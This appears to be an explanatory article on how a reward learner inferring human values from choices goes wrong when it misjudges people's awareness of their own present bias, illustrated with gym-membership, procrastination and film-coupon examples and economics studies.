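# What a reward learner gets wrong when it misjudges how well people know their own present bias

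## Present bias, self-awareness and learning from choices

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now over everything that happens later. It makes people prefer one thing while it is some way off and the opposite once it comes close. Most people have planned to ring the dentist tomorrow, then put it off when the day came. People differ in how far they foresee this. Some make the same plan again each evening and expect to keep it, while others know they will not and take precautions, such as asking a colleague to watch them make the call.

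The difference matters for systems that infer what people value from what they do, a task machine learning researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. The system, called a reward learner, observes a person's choices and estimates the rewards behind them, where a reward is a number representing how much the person values an outcome. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists route-finding in Google Maps and self-driving cars among existing uses of the technique.

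Choices are an imperfect guide to rewards. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a smoker who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A system could learn to predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker wants. Accounting for present bias partly fixes this, but it requires a further assumption about whether the smoker foresees the lapses, because people who foresee a lapse behave differently beforehand. A learner that gets this assumption wrong can estimate the strength of the bias exactly and still infer that someone likes an option because their plan to avoid it failed, or dislikes a temptation because they stayed away from it.

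### Two discount rules

Suppose a present-biased person can choose between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. On day 0 they prefer the $110, since one more day hardly matters after a month of waiting. On day 30 they prefer the $100 because they can have it immediately, even though the amounts and dates haven't changed.

Ordinary discounting cannot produce this reversal. The usual rule in economics multiplies an outcome's value by a factor δ, at or slightly below 1, for each day of delay, so an outcome t days away counts for δ^t of its full value. However far away the two outcomes are, the choice depends only on whether 110 × δ is more than 100, so it never changes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates an older result that this exponential rule is the only one based solely on the length of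 the delay that keeps preferences steady.

Psychologists have mostly used a hyperbolic rule, under which a reward t days away counts for 1/(1+kt) of its value, where k sets how steep the discounting is. With k = 1, which is exaggerated to keep the arithmetic simple, $110 tomorrow counts as 55 against $100 today. If both payments are moved thirty days later, they count as 100/31 and 110/32, or about 3.2 and 3.4, so the larger one is worth more. The ranking flips when the $100 is nine days away.

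Economists have preferred a rule with two parameters. A reward today counts in full, and a reward t days from now counts for βδ^t of its value. The actual present-bias factor, β, is below 1 and applies equally to all later rewards, whether they come tomorrow or next year. Suppose β is 0.8, δ is 1, and the choice is between a payment of 100 on day 30 and a later payment of 110. From a month away, the payments count as 80 and 88. The ranking flips only on day 30, when they count as 100 and 88. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, trace the rule to a 1968 model of how one generation weighs the interests of the next, which economists later applied to a single person. In typical estimates, β is well below 1 and δ is close to 1.

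In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) think the two-parameter rule is closer to the psychology, because most of the departure from ordinary discounting seems to concern the present moment. They grant that there is little direct evidence comparing it with the alternative. They also explain that a lower δ can't replace β, because nobody discounts the coming year as steeply as that would require. An ordinary discounter who cared 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow would, by compounding, care roughly 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year.

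Dollars in these examples stand in for enjoyment and discomfort, which both rules discount according to when a person feels them. Someone who can borrow freely has no reason to let impatience decide when to be paid. "Reward" therefore means the value of an outcome before either rule is applied. Which self's valuation should count is disputed. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the long-run view, which amounts to setting β to 1, but acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion.

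### Naive, sophisticated and partially naive planners

A discount rule is enough to determine a single choice, but when that choice leads to others, a person's decision also depends on what they expect to do later. Economists write β̂ for the present-bias factor that people expect their future selves to apply. A naive person expects no future bias (β̂ = 1), a sophisticated person predicts it exactly (β̂ = β), and a partially naive person expects some bias but underestimates it (β < β̂ < 1). O'Donoghue and Rabin introduced this intermediate case in *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), arguing that any degree of naivety can change the model's predictions.

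*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) includes a three-day example that shows how each planner reasons. A person has until Saturday to finish a task that grows more unpleasant with delay. Suppose the reward for doing it is −4 on Thursday, −6 on Friday and −9 on Saturday, with β = ½ and δ = 1. Without present bias, the person would do the task on Thursday.

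The naive planner ranks the days on Thursday and assumes that the ranking will last. Thursday's cost is immediate, so it counts in full, as 4. Friday's cost of 6 counts as half, or 3, and Saturday's counts as 4.5. Friday looks best, so the planner waits. On Friday, the cost of 6 is immediate and counts in full, while Saturday's still counts as 4.5, so the planner waits again. The planner ends up doing the work on Saturday, which on Thursday had looked like the worst of the three days.

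The sophisticated planner works backwards. Economists picture the person as a series of selves, one for each day, each in charge of that day only. The Friday self will choose between 6 now and what feels like 4.5 on Saturday, and will wait. If the Thursday self leaves the task, it will therefore be done on Saturday. Thursday's choice is then between 4 today and what feels like 4.5 on Saturday, so the person does the task at once. This planner is just as biased as the naive one and would also prefer to do the task on Friday, but knows that the Friday self would put it off.

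Sarver's (2024) lecture notes, *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe the partially naive planner's decision in two steps. The planner first works out what later selves would do if their factor were β̂, and then chooses today's action with the true β. In the three-day task, the choice depends on what the planner expects of the Friday self, who would act if 6 were less than 9 × β̂. The planner therefore delays like a fully naive person if β̂ is above ⅔, and acts as promptly as a sophisticated one if it is below ⅔. A slight misjudgement of oneself may thus change nothing. But for any gap between β̂ and β, however narrow, Sarver constructs a task on which the partially naive person loses a great deal by putting the work off and the sophisticated person does not.

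Foresight can help or hurt. It helps in the example of a delayed report, which O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) made standard in *Doing It Now or Later*, and hurts in their companion example of a film seen too early.

The hyperbolic rule has no β for a person to misjudge. For this rule, Evans and colleagues distinguish naive from sophisticated planners by the day from which they expect tomorrow's self to measure delay. The naive planner expects tomorrow's self to still measure from today, while the sophisticated planner correctly expects tomorrow's self to measure from tomorrow.

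People seem to be partly aware of their own present bias. Some adopt commitment devices, which restrict or penalise their own later choices, such as a savings club that locks money away until Christmas. A fully naive person would see no use for one. Yet people also keep predicting that they will have the willpower to quit smoking tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin took these two observations as a sign that people have some foresight, but too little. In their later paper, they cautioned that what looks like a commitment device may not be one. A person who buys snacks in small packets may be guarding against overeating, or may wrongly believe every week that one packet will be enough.

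### From choices back to rewards

A reward learner runs a planner in reverse. Given a person's rewards, a planner yields choices; given the choices, the learner asks which rewards would have led to them. This is inverse planning, and its usual form is Bayes' rule:

P(rewards | choices) ∝ P(choices | rewards) × P(rewards)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible each set of rewards was before the learner observed any choices. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with those rewards would have made the observed choices. To compute the likelihood, the learner needs an observation model, which describes how rewards produce choices. This model includes a discount rule and, for a present-biased person, must also include a degree of self-awareness.

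The model also includes choice noise, since nobody picks the best option every time. The standard assumption is that a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(α × value), where value is how good the option looks at the moment of choice. When α = 0, choices are uniformly random, and as α grows, the person more reliably picks whichever option looks best.

From here on, β means only the present-bias factor, as it does in the economics of present bias, and α is the noise parameter. Bajgar and colleagues use β for choice noise and call it a rationality coefficient. Skalse and Abate also use β for choice noise, but call it temperature. Kleinberg and colleagues represent present bias by multiplying present costs by a number b greater than 1, so their b is 1/β.

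In the usual observation model, the person discounts exponentially, plans perfectly and departs from the plan only through random error. Evans and colleagues object that human departures are systematic. If a bias repeatedly keeps someone from choosing what they prefer, a learner that allows only for random error will tend to infer that they don't prefer it. Researchers face a similar difficulty when inferring the preferences of language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) addresses it by estimating preferences and decision errors together.

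A learner with the correct β can still misinterpret a person's choices. In the three-day task, suppose the learner knows that β is ½, that Friday's cost is 6 and that Saturday's is 9. It does not know the person's cost of working on Thursday, and starts by treating 2, 4 and 6 as equally likely. It then sees the person skip Thursday. How strongly this counts against a low cost depends on when the person expected to do the task. A naive person expected to do it on Friday, which felt like a cost of 3. A sophisticated person knew they would put it off until Saturday, which felt like 4.5, so they would have skipped Thursday only if its cost was 6.

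With α = 2, and with noise in Thursday's choice only to keep the arithmetic short, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Thursday's cost | Before | After the person waits, if the learner assumes naivety | After the person waits, if the learner assumes sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 6% | under 1% |
| 4 | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| 6 | 33% | 50% | 78% |

The two learners have the same prior, value of β and observation. Self-awareness affects the likelihood only through later choices, so it has no effect when there are none. If the person had been given the task on Friday, both types would have compared 6 with 4.5 and put it off until Saturday, so a learner could have assumed either type without affecting what it inferred. O'Donoghue and Rabin note in a footnote that whether a person is naive or sophisticated makes no difference in a one-off choice.

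### The four combinations of true and assumed type

More observations do not correct the mistake. Suppose the true cost of Thursday work is 4, and the learner, which can now infer any cost, observes the same person facing the same task over many weeks. A naive person will wait on about 88 per cent of Thursdays. A learner that assumes the person is sophisticated can match that figure exactly, but only by setting Thursday's cost at 5.5. A sophisticated person will do the task on about 73 per cent of Thursdays, and a learner that assumes the person is naive can match this with a cost of 2.5.

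| | Learner assumes a naive person | Learner assumes a sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|
| **Person is naive** | 4, correct | 5.5, too high |
| **Person is sophisticated** | 2.5, too low | 4, correct |

In two of the four cells, the observation model is misspecified, meaning that it differs from how the person actually chooses. One error is treating a naive person as sophisticated. The person meant to work on Friday but didn't. The learner assumes they foresaw this and infers that they strongly dislike working on Thursday. The other error is treating a sophisticated person as naive. The person worked on Thursday to keep the job from sliding to Saturday, but the learner assumes they didn't foresee that risk and concludes that they hardly minded working on Thursday.

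Both errors are 1.5 in size, which is β times the difference between Saturday's cost and Friday's. This is the difference between the two types' expected costs of waiting. If β had been above ⅔, the Friday self would have done the task as planned, both types would have predicted this, and their expected costs would have been the same. The direction of the error is specific to this task and may not hold in others.

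A good fit doesn't rule out these errors, since each wrong model matches the Thursday record perfectly. Data from more varied circumstances would help. If Saturday's cost rose from 9 to 11 in some weeks, a sophisticated person would work on Thursday more often, because waiting would now feel like 5.5, while a naive person would carry on as before, still expecting to finish on Friday. With such data, a learner could estimate self-awareness along with the rewards. Evans and colleagues do this in their model of a walker who may give in to a donut shop or take a detour around it, where the planner's type is a separate variable from the steepness k.

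Such data are scarce outside invented examples. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that estimating naivety requires choices that reflect people's predictions of their own later behaviour, and that economists have had trouble finding clean ones. Many methods instead assume how well people know their own bias. For example, the technique in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) recovers present bias from sequences of choices by assuming that people are sophisticated, and does not readily extend to people who are fully or partly naive.

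## A gym membership that is bought and not used

Skalse and Abate illustrate naive and sophisticated planning with a gym membership. A person first chooses between buying a membership, which has a reward of −1, and going home, which has a reward of 0. Someone who buys then chooses between exercising, which has a reward of −16, and going home. Exercising brings a further reward of 30 one step later. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1+t).

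At the start, the full plan of buying, exercising and enjoying the benefit is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

This is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, the fee is in the past, the effort is immediate and the benefit is one step away. Exercising is now worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Going home is worth 0, so the person would rather do that.

The naive person buys the membership expecting to use it, then goes home instead of to the gym. The sophisticated person foresees that they would go home too, so they see the membership as only a cost and don't buy it. This saves them the fee, but neither person goes to the gym, even though a visit would be worth 14 to each of them without discounting.

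### Inferring the rewards without noise

Suppose a learner is given the discount rule but not the rewards, and observes the naive person buy a membership and go home. If it assumes the person is naive, it can easily explain this, because the plan seemed good in advance but no longer did at the gym door. If it assumes the person is sophisticated, it must infer that they knew they would go home and bought the membership anyway. Without choice noise, and ignoring exact ties, this makes sense only if buying is itself worth at least 0, so the learner might infer that the person enjoys belonging to a gym. If it has already been given the fee as a cost, it can't explain the behaviour.

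The opposite mistake occurs when a sophisticated person doesn't buy and the learner assumes they are naive. The learner treats the decision as a rejection of the full plan and infers that the plan is worth at most 0, when it is really worth 1. It could attribute the low value to a higher fee, more unpleasant exercise or a smaller benefit. It has no further evidence to distinguish these explanations, because someone who never buys never faces the second decision.

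### Inferring the rewards with noise

Real choices are less regular, and a learner that allows for noise can explain them in more ways. Let α = 1, and suppose both planners know their own choices are noisy, as in the model Evans and colleagues use. When one of two options is worth 0, the person takes the other with probability 1/(1 + exp(−value)).

After buying, exercising is worth −1 to both types, so either exercises with probability 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 0.27.

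Self-awareness matters only when they decide whether to buy. On that day, both types value a visit at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, but they disagree about how likely it is. The naive person expects to go on valuing it at 2, and so to exercise with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.881. The sophisticated person correctly expects 0.269. Buying is therefore worth

- −1 + 0.881 × 2 = 0.762 to the naive person, who buys with probability 0.68
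- −1 + 0.269 × 2 = −0.462 to the sophisticated person, who buys with probability 0.39.

Suppose the learner sees enough choices to know these rates exactly. Call the rewards for buying, exercising and the later benefit F, E and B. The exercise rate of 0.269 tells the learner that E + B/2 = −1, whichever type it assumes. To match the naive person's buying rate, a learner that assumes sophistication also needs

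F + 0.269 × (E/2 + B/3) = 0.762

If the learner already has the right values for exercise and the benefit, the second term is 0.538 and F must be +0.22, so the learner treats paying the fee as a small pleasure.

If the learner is instead given the fee of −1, the value of a visit on the day of purchase, E/2 + B/3, must be 1.762/0.269, or 6.55. The exercise rate requires E to be −1 − B/2, so B/12 − 0.5 = 6.55. The benefit is then about 85 and exercise about −43. The learner therefore overestimates both the person's dislike of exercise and the benefit they place on it by a factor of nearly three. It must overestimate both, because a larger benefit alone would make the person exercise more often than they do.

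Many solutions lie in between. For example, a fee of 0, exercise at −21 and a benefit of 40 would fit the same two rates almost exactly. One wrong assumption about self-awareness can therefore lead the learner to infer a liking for membership, form an exaggerated view of exercise, or do some of each, depending on what it already knows.

Now suppose the learner assumes naivety but sees the sophisticated person's rates. If exercise and the benefit are known, the learner infers that the person expected 0.881 × 2 = 1.762 from the visit. Buying seemed worth only −0.462, so it infers a fee of −2.22. If the fee is instead known to be −1, the expected value of the visit must be 0.538. Writing v for E/2 + B/3, the learner solves v/(1 + exp(−v)) = 0.538 and gets v ≈ 0.784. It then estimates exercise at −8.7 and the benefit at 15.4, both roughly half their true size.

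The error in the fee is 1.22 in either direction, which is the value of a visit on the day of purchase (2) times the difference between the two predicted chances of going (0.881 and 0.269).

A learner that assumes the right type recovers the true rewards if it is given either the fee or the other two values. Without either, it can't determine three rewards from two rates, even with the right model. Skalse and Abate prove general theorems about this problem.

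These results depend on whether the planners expect their own choices to be noisy. In Skalse and Abate's own version, people choose noisily but plan as though they won't. The naive person then buys with probability 0.73 and the sophisticated one with probability 0.27. To explain the naive person's behaviour, a learner that assumes sophistication must now set the reward for buying at +1. It can't explain that behaviour by adjusting the benefit of exercise, because in this model a sophisticated person who leans towards going home ignores the chance that they will exercise.

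When planners do anticipate their noise, the learner exaggerates more as the noise falls. At α = 3, people exercise after only about 5 per cent of purchases. A learner that assumes sophistication and knows the fee must then value exercise at about −256 and the benefit at about 511 to explain why a naive person keeps buying. Without noise, no values, however large, would explain the purchases.

### Which further observations would help

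A temporary discount on the membership adds the same amount to the value of buying under every fitted model. The models therefore all predict the same rise in purchases, so the discount would not reveal the mistake.

Making the visit itself easier would be more informative. Suppose the gym opens a branch nearby, which changes the value of exercising from −16 to −14. All the models predict that 73 per cent of buyers will now exercise, but they disagree about how many people will buy. The naive person buys 87 per cent of the time. The learner that wrongly assumes sophistication predicts 92 per cent if it has the wrong value for the fee, and 99 per cent if it has the wrong values for exercise and the benefit. It predicts too large a response because it assumes the person realises how much more often they will go, when the naive person already expected to go most of the time.

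### Advice about renewing

Suppose the membership runs out and the learner must advise the person whether to renew it. Every fitted model predicts 27 per cent attendance, so the advice depends only on the inferred rewards and on whose valuation counts. The table gives the value of renewing, first as the person would discount it on the day of purchase and then without discounting, the long-run view that O'Donoghue and Rabin favour.

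| Rewards used for the advice | Buying | Exercising | Benefit | Value of renewing, discounted | Value of renewing, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards, either type | −1 | −16 | 30 | −0.5 | 2.8 |
| Naive person treated as sophisticated, fee inferred | +0.22 | −16 | 30 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Naive person treated as sophisticated, fee known | −1 | −43.3 | 84.6 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| Sophisticated person treated as naive, fee inferred | −2.22 | −16 | 30 | −1.7 | 1.5 |
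| Sophisticated person treated as naive, fee known | −1 | −8.7 | 15.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The right advice under the discounted measure is to let the membership lapse. The learner that wrongly assumes sophistication would recommend that the naive person renew. It would infer that the person knew how rarely they would go, so the purchase must have been worthwhile. The learner that wrongly assumes naivety would correctly recommend that the sophisticated person not renew, but it would overstate the loss.

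Measured without discounting, even occasional visits justify the fee, so every learner would recommend renewing at the current price, but their recommendations would differ if the price rose. After an increase of 2, renewing would still be worth 0.8 to the sophisticated person, but a learner that assumed naivety would recommend cancelling. After an increase of 3.5, renewing would leave the naive person worse off, but a learner that assumed sophistication would still recommend it.

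The two mistaken inferences also lead to different advice about exercise. A learner that infers that the naive person likes being a member still values each visit correctly, at 14. A learner that misjudges exercise and its benefit values each visit at 41, which might seem to justify a lot of nagging.

All of this depends on the visits that noise produces. Without noise, the person never goes, and an unused membership is worth −1 by either measure. The right advice would then be to cancel it unless attendance could be improved. A learner that had inferred that the person enjoyed belonging to a gym would instead keep renewing it.

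### Records from three health clubs

Many people do pay for a gym that they seldom visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three clubs in New England, using billing records and a log of every visit between 1997 and 2001. At the two more expensive clubs, members could choose between three arrangements:

- a monthly contract, usually $70 to $85 without an employer's subsidy, which renewed itself until they cancelled
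- an annual contract, which cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year
- payment by the visit, at $12 each or $100 for a pass covering ten.

The 866 people who started on an unsubsidised monthly contract paid an average of about $75 a month over their first six months and went 4.4 times a month. That comes to about $17 a visit, compared with $10 a visit using the pass. Four in five would have saved money with the pass. Monthly members who had joined early enough to be followed for longest spent an average of about $1,400 in total, and could have saved about $600 of that.

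Members' contracts and their attendance suggest different rewards. Someone who saw only the contracts and assumed that members knew how often they would go would conclude that members went at least twice a week. DellaVigna and Malmendier warn economists against this inference. A reward learner makes the same inference when it assumes sophistication and sees purchases but not visits.

Members' expectations are harder to establish because the clubs did not ask about them. DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 gym users in a Californian shopping mall, who predicted an average of 9.5 visits for the following month. Average attendance in the club records was about 4.2 visits a month. The gap resembles the one between the naive planner's forecast of 88 per cent and the actual rate of 27 per cent, but the forecasts and the visits come from different people in different US states. When the interviewers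 asked the same 48 people to imagine going five times a month, 30 preferred the pass and 18 chose the more expensive option, a $70 monthly contract. Most of them therefore seem to have understood the prices well enough.

### Rival explanations

DellaVigna and Malmendier consider nine explanations for the records. One is that members get something from the contract itself, such as feeling virtuous or impressing friends. The learner inferred this when it turned the fee into a reward of +0.22. DellaVigna and Malmendier object that a ten-visit pass also comes with a card to show people. An annual contract should also make members feel more virtuous than a monthly one, and so more eager to keep it. But monthly members were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after 14 months, even though they had paid extra for the freedom to leave and had visited less often at first.

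Another explanation is that the members are sophisticated. A sophisticated person has no reason to buy in the small decision problem, but a real membership removes the charge for each visit, which might get its owner to go more often. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) describes how people who dislike wasting money may also pay in advance so that the thought of wasting the fee will push them to go. In both cases, the membership is a commitment device. A learner that doesn't model this could mistake a sophisticated person for a naive one, or infer that they like paying fees.

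The purchase alone doesn't distinguish these people from naive buyers, so DellaVigna and Malmendier look at cancellation. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, and the member paid $187 in fees for that time. A fifth of members waited at least four months. Cancelling took a letter or a trip to the club, and DellaVigna and Malmendier value that effort at less than $15.

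They then use the two-parameter discount rule to calculate how long present-biased people would put off cancelling. If cancelling would save $1 a day, a sophisticated planner with β = 0.8 waits about five days, and one with β = 0.5 waits less than 15. A naive planner with β = 0.7 waits more than 60, because each day they expect to cancel soon and see little harm in a short delay. The naive planner's wait matches the average delay in the records, and the same β gives the right share of very long delays. This match is good evidence against full sophistication, but it depends on the trouble of cancelling varying little from day to day. If it varied much more, the naive planner would cancel sooner, on a day when cancelling was easy.

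Another kind of overconfidence would also fit the findings. DellaVigna and Malmendier acknowledge that people who overestimate how efficiently they will get things done would expect to exercise more and cancel sooner than they do, even if they had no self-control problem. Sales pressure could explain many of the findings too, though not the forecasts in the mall. To partly check whether members hadn't heard of the cheaper option, the researchers looked at 1,566 monthly members whose health insurer had told them about a $6 rate per visit. These members still paid over $10 a visit.

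Forgetting may also account for a good part of the delay in cancelling, although DellaVigna and Malmendier argue that it can't explain why members overpay from the start, and that people who knew they were forgetful would avoid a contract that renews itself. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied payments for ten subscription services in the United States and found that cancellations jumped in the month when a customer's bank card was replaced. Customers then had to enter new card details to keep the service, and many let it go. In a model where inattention explains the pattern, customers actively decide whether to stay subscribed in only about 18 per cent of ordinary months. A model in which cancelling is a nuisance also fits the data. Einav and colleagues can't distinguish between the two explanations using payment records, but they suspect that inattention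 matters more.

For a reward learner, this makes a renewed membership much weaker evidence than a new one. In the small decision problem, every purchase is a choice. A learner that treated automatic renewals the same way would count months in which the person never thought about the gym as repeated signs that they valued it. Whether people foresee their own inertia also matters. Einav and colleagues cite a newspaper experiment in which fewer people signed up when the subscription would renew itself, which suggests that people partly foresee their inertia.

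Many gym members don't learn from experience how rarely they go, and biased memory may be one reason. In *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024) compared the entry records of 1,292 members of a gym at an American university with what the members remembered and predicted about their attendance. On average, members went on 23 per cent of days but overestimated their past rate by 9 percentage points and their future rate by 15. They were also more likely to remember the days they had gone than the days they hadn't.

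Sial and colleagues then split the members into two groups by how much they overestimated their past visits, and estimated present bias and self-awareness for each group. Present bias was almost identical in the two groups, but the members who overestimated more foresaw only about a quarter of their bias, while the others foresaw about half. So even an exact measure of these members' present bias would not be enough for a reward learner to infer how often they had expected to go when they joined. Both groups also fall between the naive and sophisticated planners, so a learner restricted to those two types would be wrong about the average member of either group.

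## A report put off and a film seen too early

Foresight saved the sophisticated person a gym fee, but it can also make someone worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin show both effects with two examples set on the same four Saturdays. A person usually goes to the cinema on Saturdays, and this month's films get better each week. The person values the mediocre film in the first week at 3, the good one in the second at 5, the great one in the third at 8 and the Johnny Depp film in the fourth at 13. In both examples β is ½ and δ is 1, so anything in a later week counts for half as much as it would now.

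### The report

In the first example, the person has four weeks to write a report for work and must miss one Saturday's film to do it. The report brings the same benefit whenever they write it, so the weeks differ only in how good the missed film is. Someone without present bias writes it in week 1, when the film is mediocre.

A present-biased person compares the burden of writing the report now with the burden of putting it off, which depends on when they expect to write it.

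| Week | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, to the naive person | Cost of waiting, to the sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (expects week 2), so waits | 2.5 (expects week 2), so waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (expects week 3), so waits | 6.5 (expects week 4), so writes |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (expects week 4), so waits | 6.5 (expects week 4), so would wait |
| 4 | 13 | has to write | would have to write |

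On the first Saturday, both people put the report off, intending to write it in week 2. The naive person then puts it off twice more and misses the film they most wanted to see. The sophisticated person writes it in week 2 because they know they wouldn't write it in week 3, so their choice is between missing the good film now and missing the best film later.

### The film

In the second example, a person has a coupon for one film and can't afford another. Someone without present bias waits for the best film.

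The naive person also plans to wait for the best film. In each of the first two weeks they do wait, because the best film feels worth 6.5 and the films showing are worth only 3 and 5. In week 3 they can see the great film immediately, which is worth 8 to them, so they see it instead of waiting.

The sophisticated person foresees giving in. They know that in week 2, waiting would lead to the great film, which would feel worth only 4, so they would take the good film, which is worth 5. In week 1, waiting would therefore lead to the good film, which feels worth only 2.5, so they use the coupon on the mediocre film, which is worth 3. They would gladly commit to the best film or even the great one, but the example gives them no way to do so.

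### Why awareness helps in one case and hurts in the other

The sophisticated person acts sooner in both examples. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when someone has to do something exactly once, a sophisticated person never does it later than a naive person with the same preferences. The sophisticated person expects less of their later selves, which makes waiting less attractive.

Whether acting sooner is an improvement depends on whether the cost or the reward is immediate. Present bias encourages people to put off an immediate cost, and pessimism about the future counteracts that delay. But present bias also encourages people to rush to an immediate reward, and the same pessimism adds to their haste.

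Even when costs are immediate, pessimism about their future self-control can make a person act too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a person must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday and miss that day's televised sport, worth 3, 8 or 13 respectively. The paper is worth 12 if they write it on Friday and 18 if they write it at the weekend. Without present bias, they would choose Saturday. A sophisticated person expects that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write a worse paper on Friday. A learner that assumed the person was naive, and was given everything except the value of Saturday's college football, would infer a value of at least 12 instead of the true 8.

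*Getting Rational Now or Later*, a forum post about the two cinema examples, concludes that people should be realistic about unpleasant tasks and idealistic about treats. That works for one report and one coupon, but can fail with two coupons. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider three weekly films worth 6, 11 and 21. With two coupons, the naive person (the idealist) sees the first film, planning to save the other coupon for the last, but then gives in and sees the second, for a total of 17. The sophisticated person (the realist) skips the first film, because with two coupons and only two weeks left, they are sure to see the last one. Their total is 32.

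The losses can be much larger over longer sequences of choices. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when people are minimising costs, a sophisticated person's total is at most 1/β times the lowest possible, or twice the minimum when β is ½. A naive person's costs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. When people are collecting rewards, the naive person always gets at least a fraction β of the maximum, while the sophisticated person's share can be exponentially small. These are worst cases, and Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a task with immediate costs in which the naive person does better.

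### What a learner infers from the dates

Suppose a learner is given β and the values of the first three films, but not the last, and observes the naive person writing the report in week 4. If it assumes the person is sophisticated, it will infer that in week 1 they already knew they would miss the last film, and preferred that to missing the mediocre one. Half the last film's value must then be less than 3, so the learner concludes that the film is worth less than 6, when it is actually worth 13.

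A learner that assumed no present bias would infer that the last film was worth less than 3. One that correctly assumed naivety would conclude only that it was worth less than 16, because the naive person's first two decisions would have been the same whatever the last film was worth. Only the third decision, to miss the last film rather than one worth 8, gives any information about that film's value. The wrong assumption gives a narrower range here than the correct one, but that range excludes the true value.

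If the learner assumes naivety and sees the sophisticated person use the coupon in week 1, it infers that the person could have had any later film but preferred the mediocre one. If it knows only the mediocre film's value, it concludes that no later film is worth more than 6. If it already knows that the great film is worth 8, no value for the last film can explain the choice, so it must revise something else, such as the value of the mediocre film. That value would have to be at least 6.5 if all the later values were known.

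The table gives two possible explanations for each of the four mismatches. Except in the rows that mention several films, the learner knows every value except the one it infers.

| What the person does | What the learner wrongly assumes | One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive person writes the report in week 4 | Sophistication | Best film is worth under 6 (really 13) | Each earlier film is worth over 6.5 (really 3, 5 and 8) |
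| Sophisticated person writes the report in week 2 | Naivety | Good film is worth at most 4 (really 5) | Great film is worth at least 10 (really 8) |
| Naive person sees the film in week 3 | Sophistication | Good film is worth under 4 (really 5) | Great film is worth over 10 (really 8) |
| Sophisticated person sees the film in week 1 | Naivety | Each later film is worth at most 6 (really 5, 8 and 13) | Mediocre film is worth at least 6.5 (really 3) |

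The learner makes its largest errors about the two people who do worst, the naive one with the report and the sophisticated one with the coupon. In both cases, it treats a bad outcome as evidence of what the person likes. Neither sophistication nor naivety is a safe default assumption, because assuming sophistication causes the large error with the report and assuming naivety causes the one with the coupon.

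More opportunities to delay can make the error much worse. Sarver extends the first example to any number of weeks, with the cost starting at 1.5 and growing by half each week. The naive person always finishes the report in the last week. With ten weeks, the final cost is about 58, but a learner that knew the earlier costs and assumed the person was sophisticated would infer that it was below 3. If the same numbers were the values of films, the sophisticated person would see the first film, and a learner that assumed the person was naive would conclude that none of the later films was worth more than 3.

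Allowing for choice noise softens these limits but doesn't remove the error. Suppose α is 1, the person chooses noisily but plans as though they won't, and the learner starts by treating 5 and 13 as equally likely values for the best film. After seeing the person put off one report until week 4, a learner that correctly assumes naivety gives the true value, 13, a probability of 39 per cent, while one that assumes sophistication gives it 14 per cent. Seeing the naive person's choice each month would, on average, push the second learner further towards 5.

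Without a deadline, a naive person may never do the task. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a sophisticated person won't put off forever a task that they would rather do today than never. A learner that assumes sophistication must conclude that an abandoned task wasn't worth doing. But they also find that naive people may procrastinate more over important goals than unimportant ones. When more is at stake, these people plan a more ambitious version of the task, which takes more effort and so is easier to put off. Someone might invest their savings at once if there were only one fund, but never get round to it if they intended to compare twenty. The learner could then rank the person's goals in the wrong order.

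### When the learner doesn't know the other values

These inferences depend on the learner already knowing β and most of the film values. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, ask what an observer could learn from completion dates without that knowledge. In their model, the net benefit of doing a task is drawn at random each period from the same probability distribution. The observer can't see the benefits, but knows exactly how likely the person is to finish in each period if they haven't finished earlier.

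Heidhues and Strack prove that, as long as the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, some distribution of benefits will explain the completion dates for any β and δ, whether the observer assumes full naivety or sophistication. Someone with no present bias may also leave a task until late, hoping an easier day will come. A rush before the deadline is therefore not, by itself, evidence of present bias, let alone of naivety.

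An observer can get an answer by assuming a shape for the distribution, but the answer may be an artefact of that assumption. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, the person has no present bias and the benefits are uniformly distributed. An analyst who knows δ and the correct mean and variance, but assumes one of four other common distributions, gets an estimate of β between 0.56 and 0.82. Some of these wrong models fit so closely that the analyst would struggle to notice the mistake in real data.

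Heidhues and Strack suggest also measuring how much the person would pay, at each stage, to have someone else take over the task. In their example, five periods of such data provide almost no useful information about β, while twenty are enough to estimate it closely if δ is known. Twenty periods is a lot of data to collect about one report. If a learner has only a few dates to go on, what it infers will depend largely on its initial beliefs about what the person likes.

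### Scheduling advice

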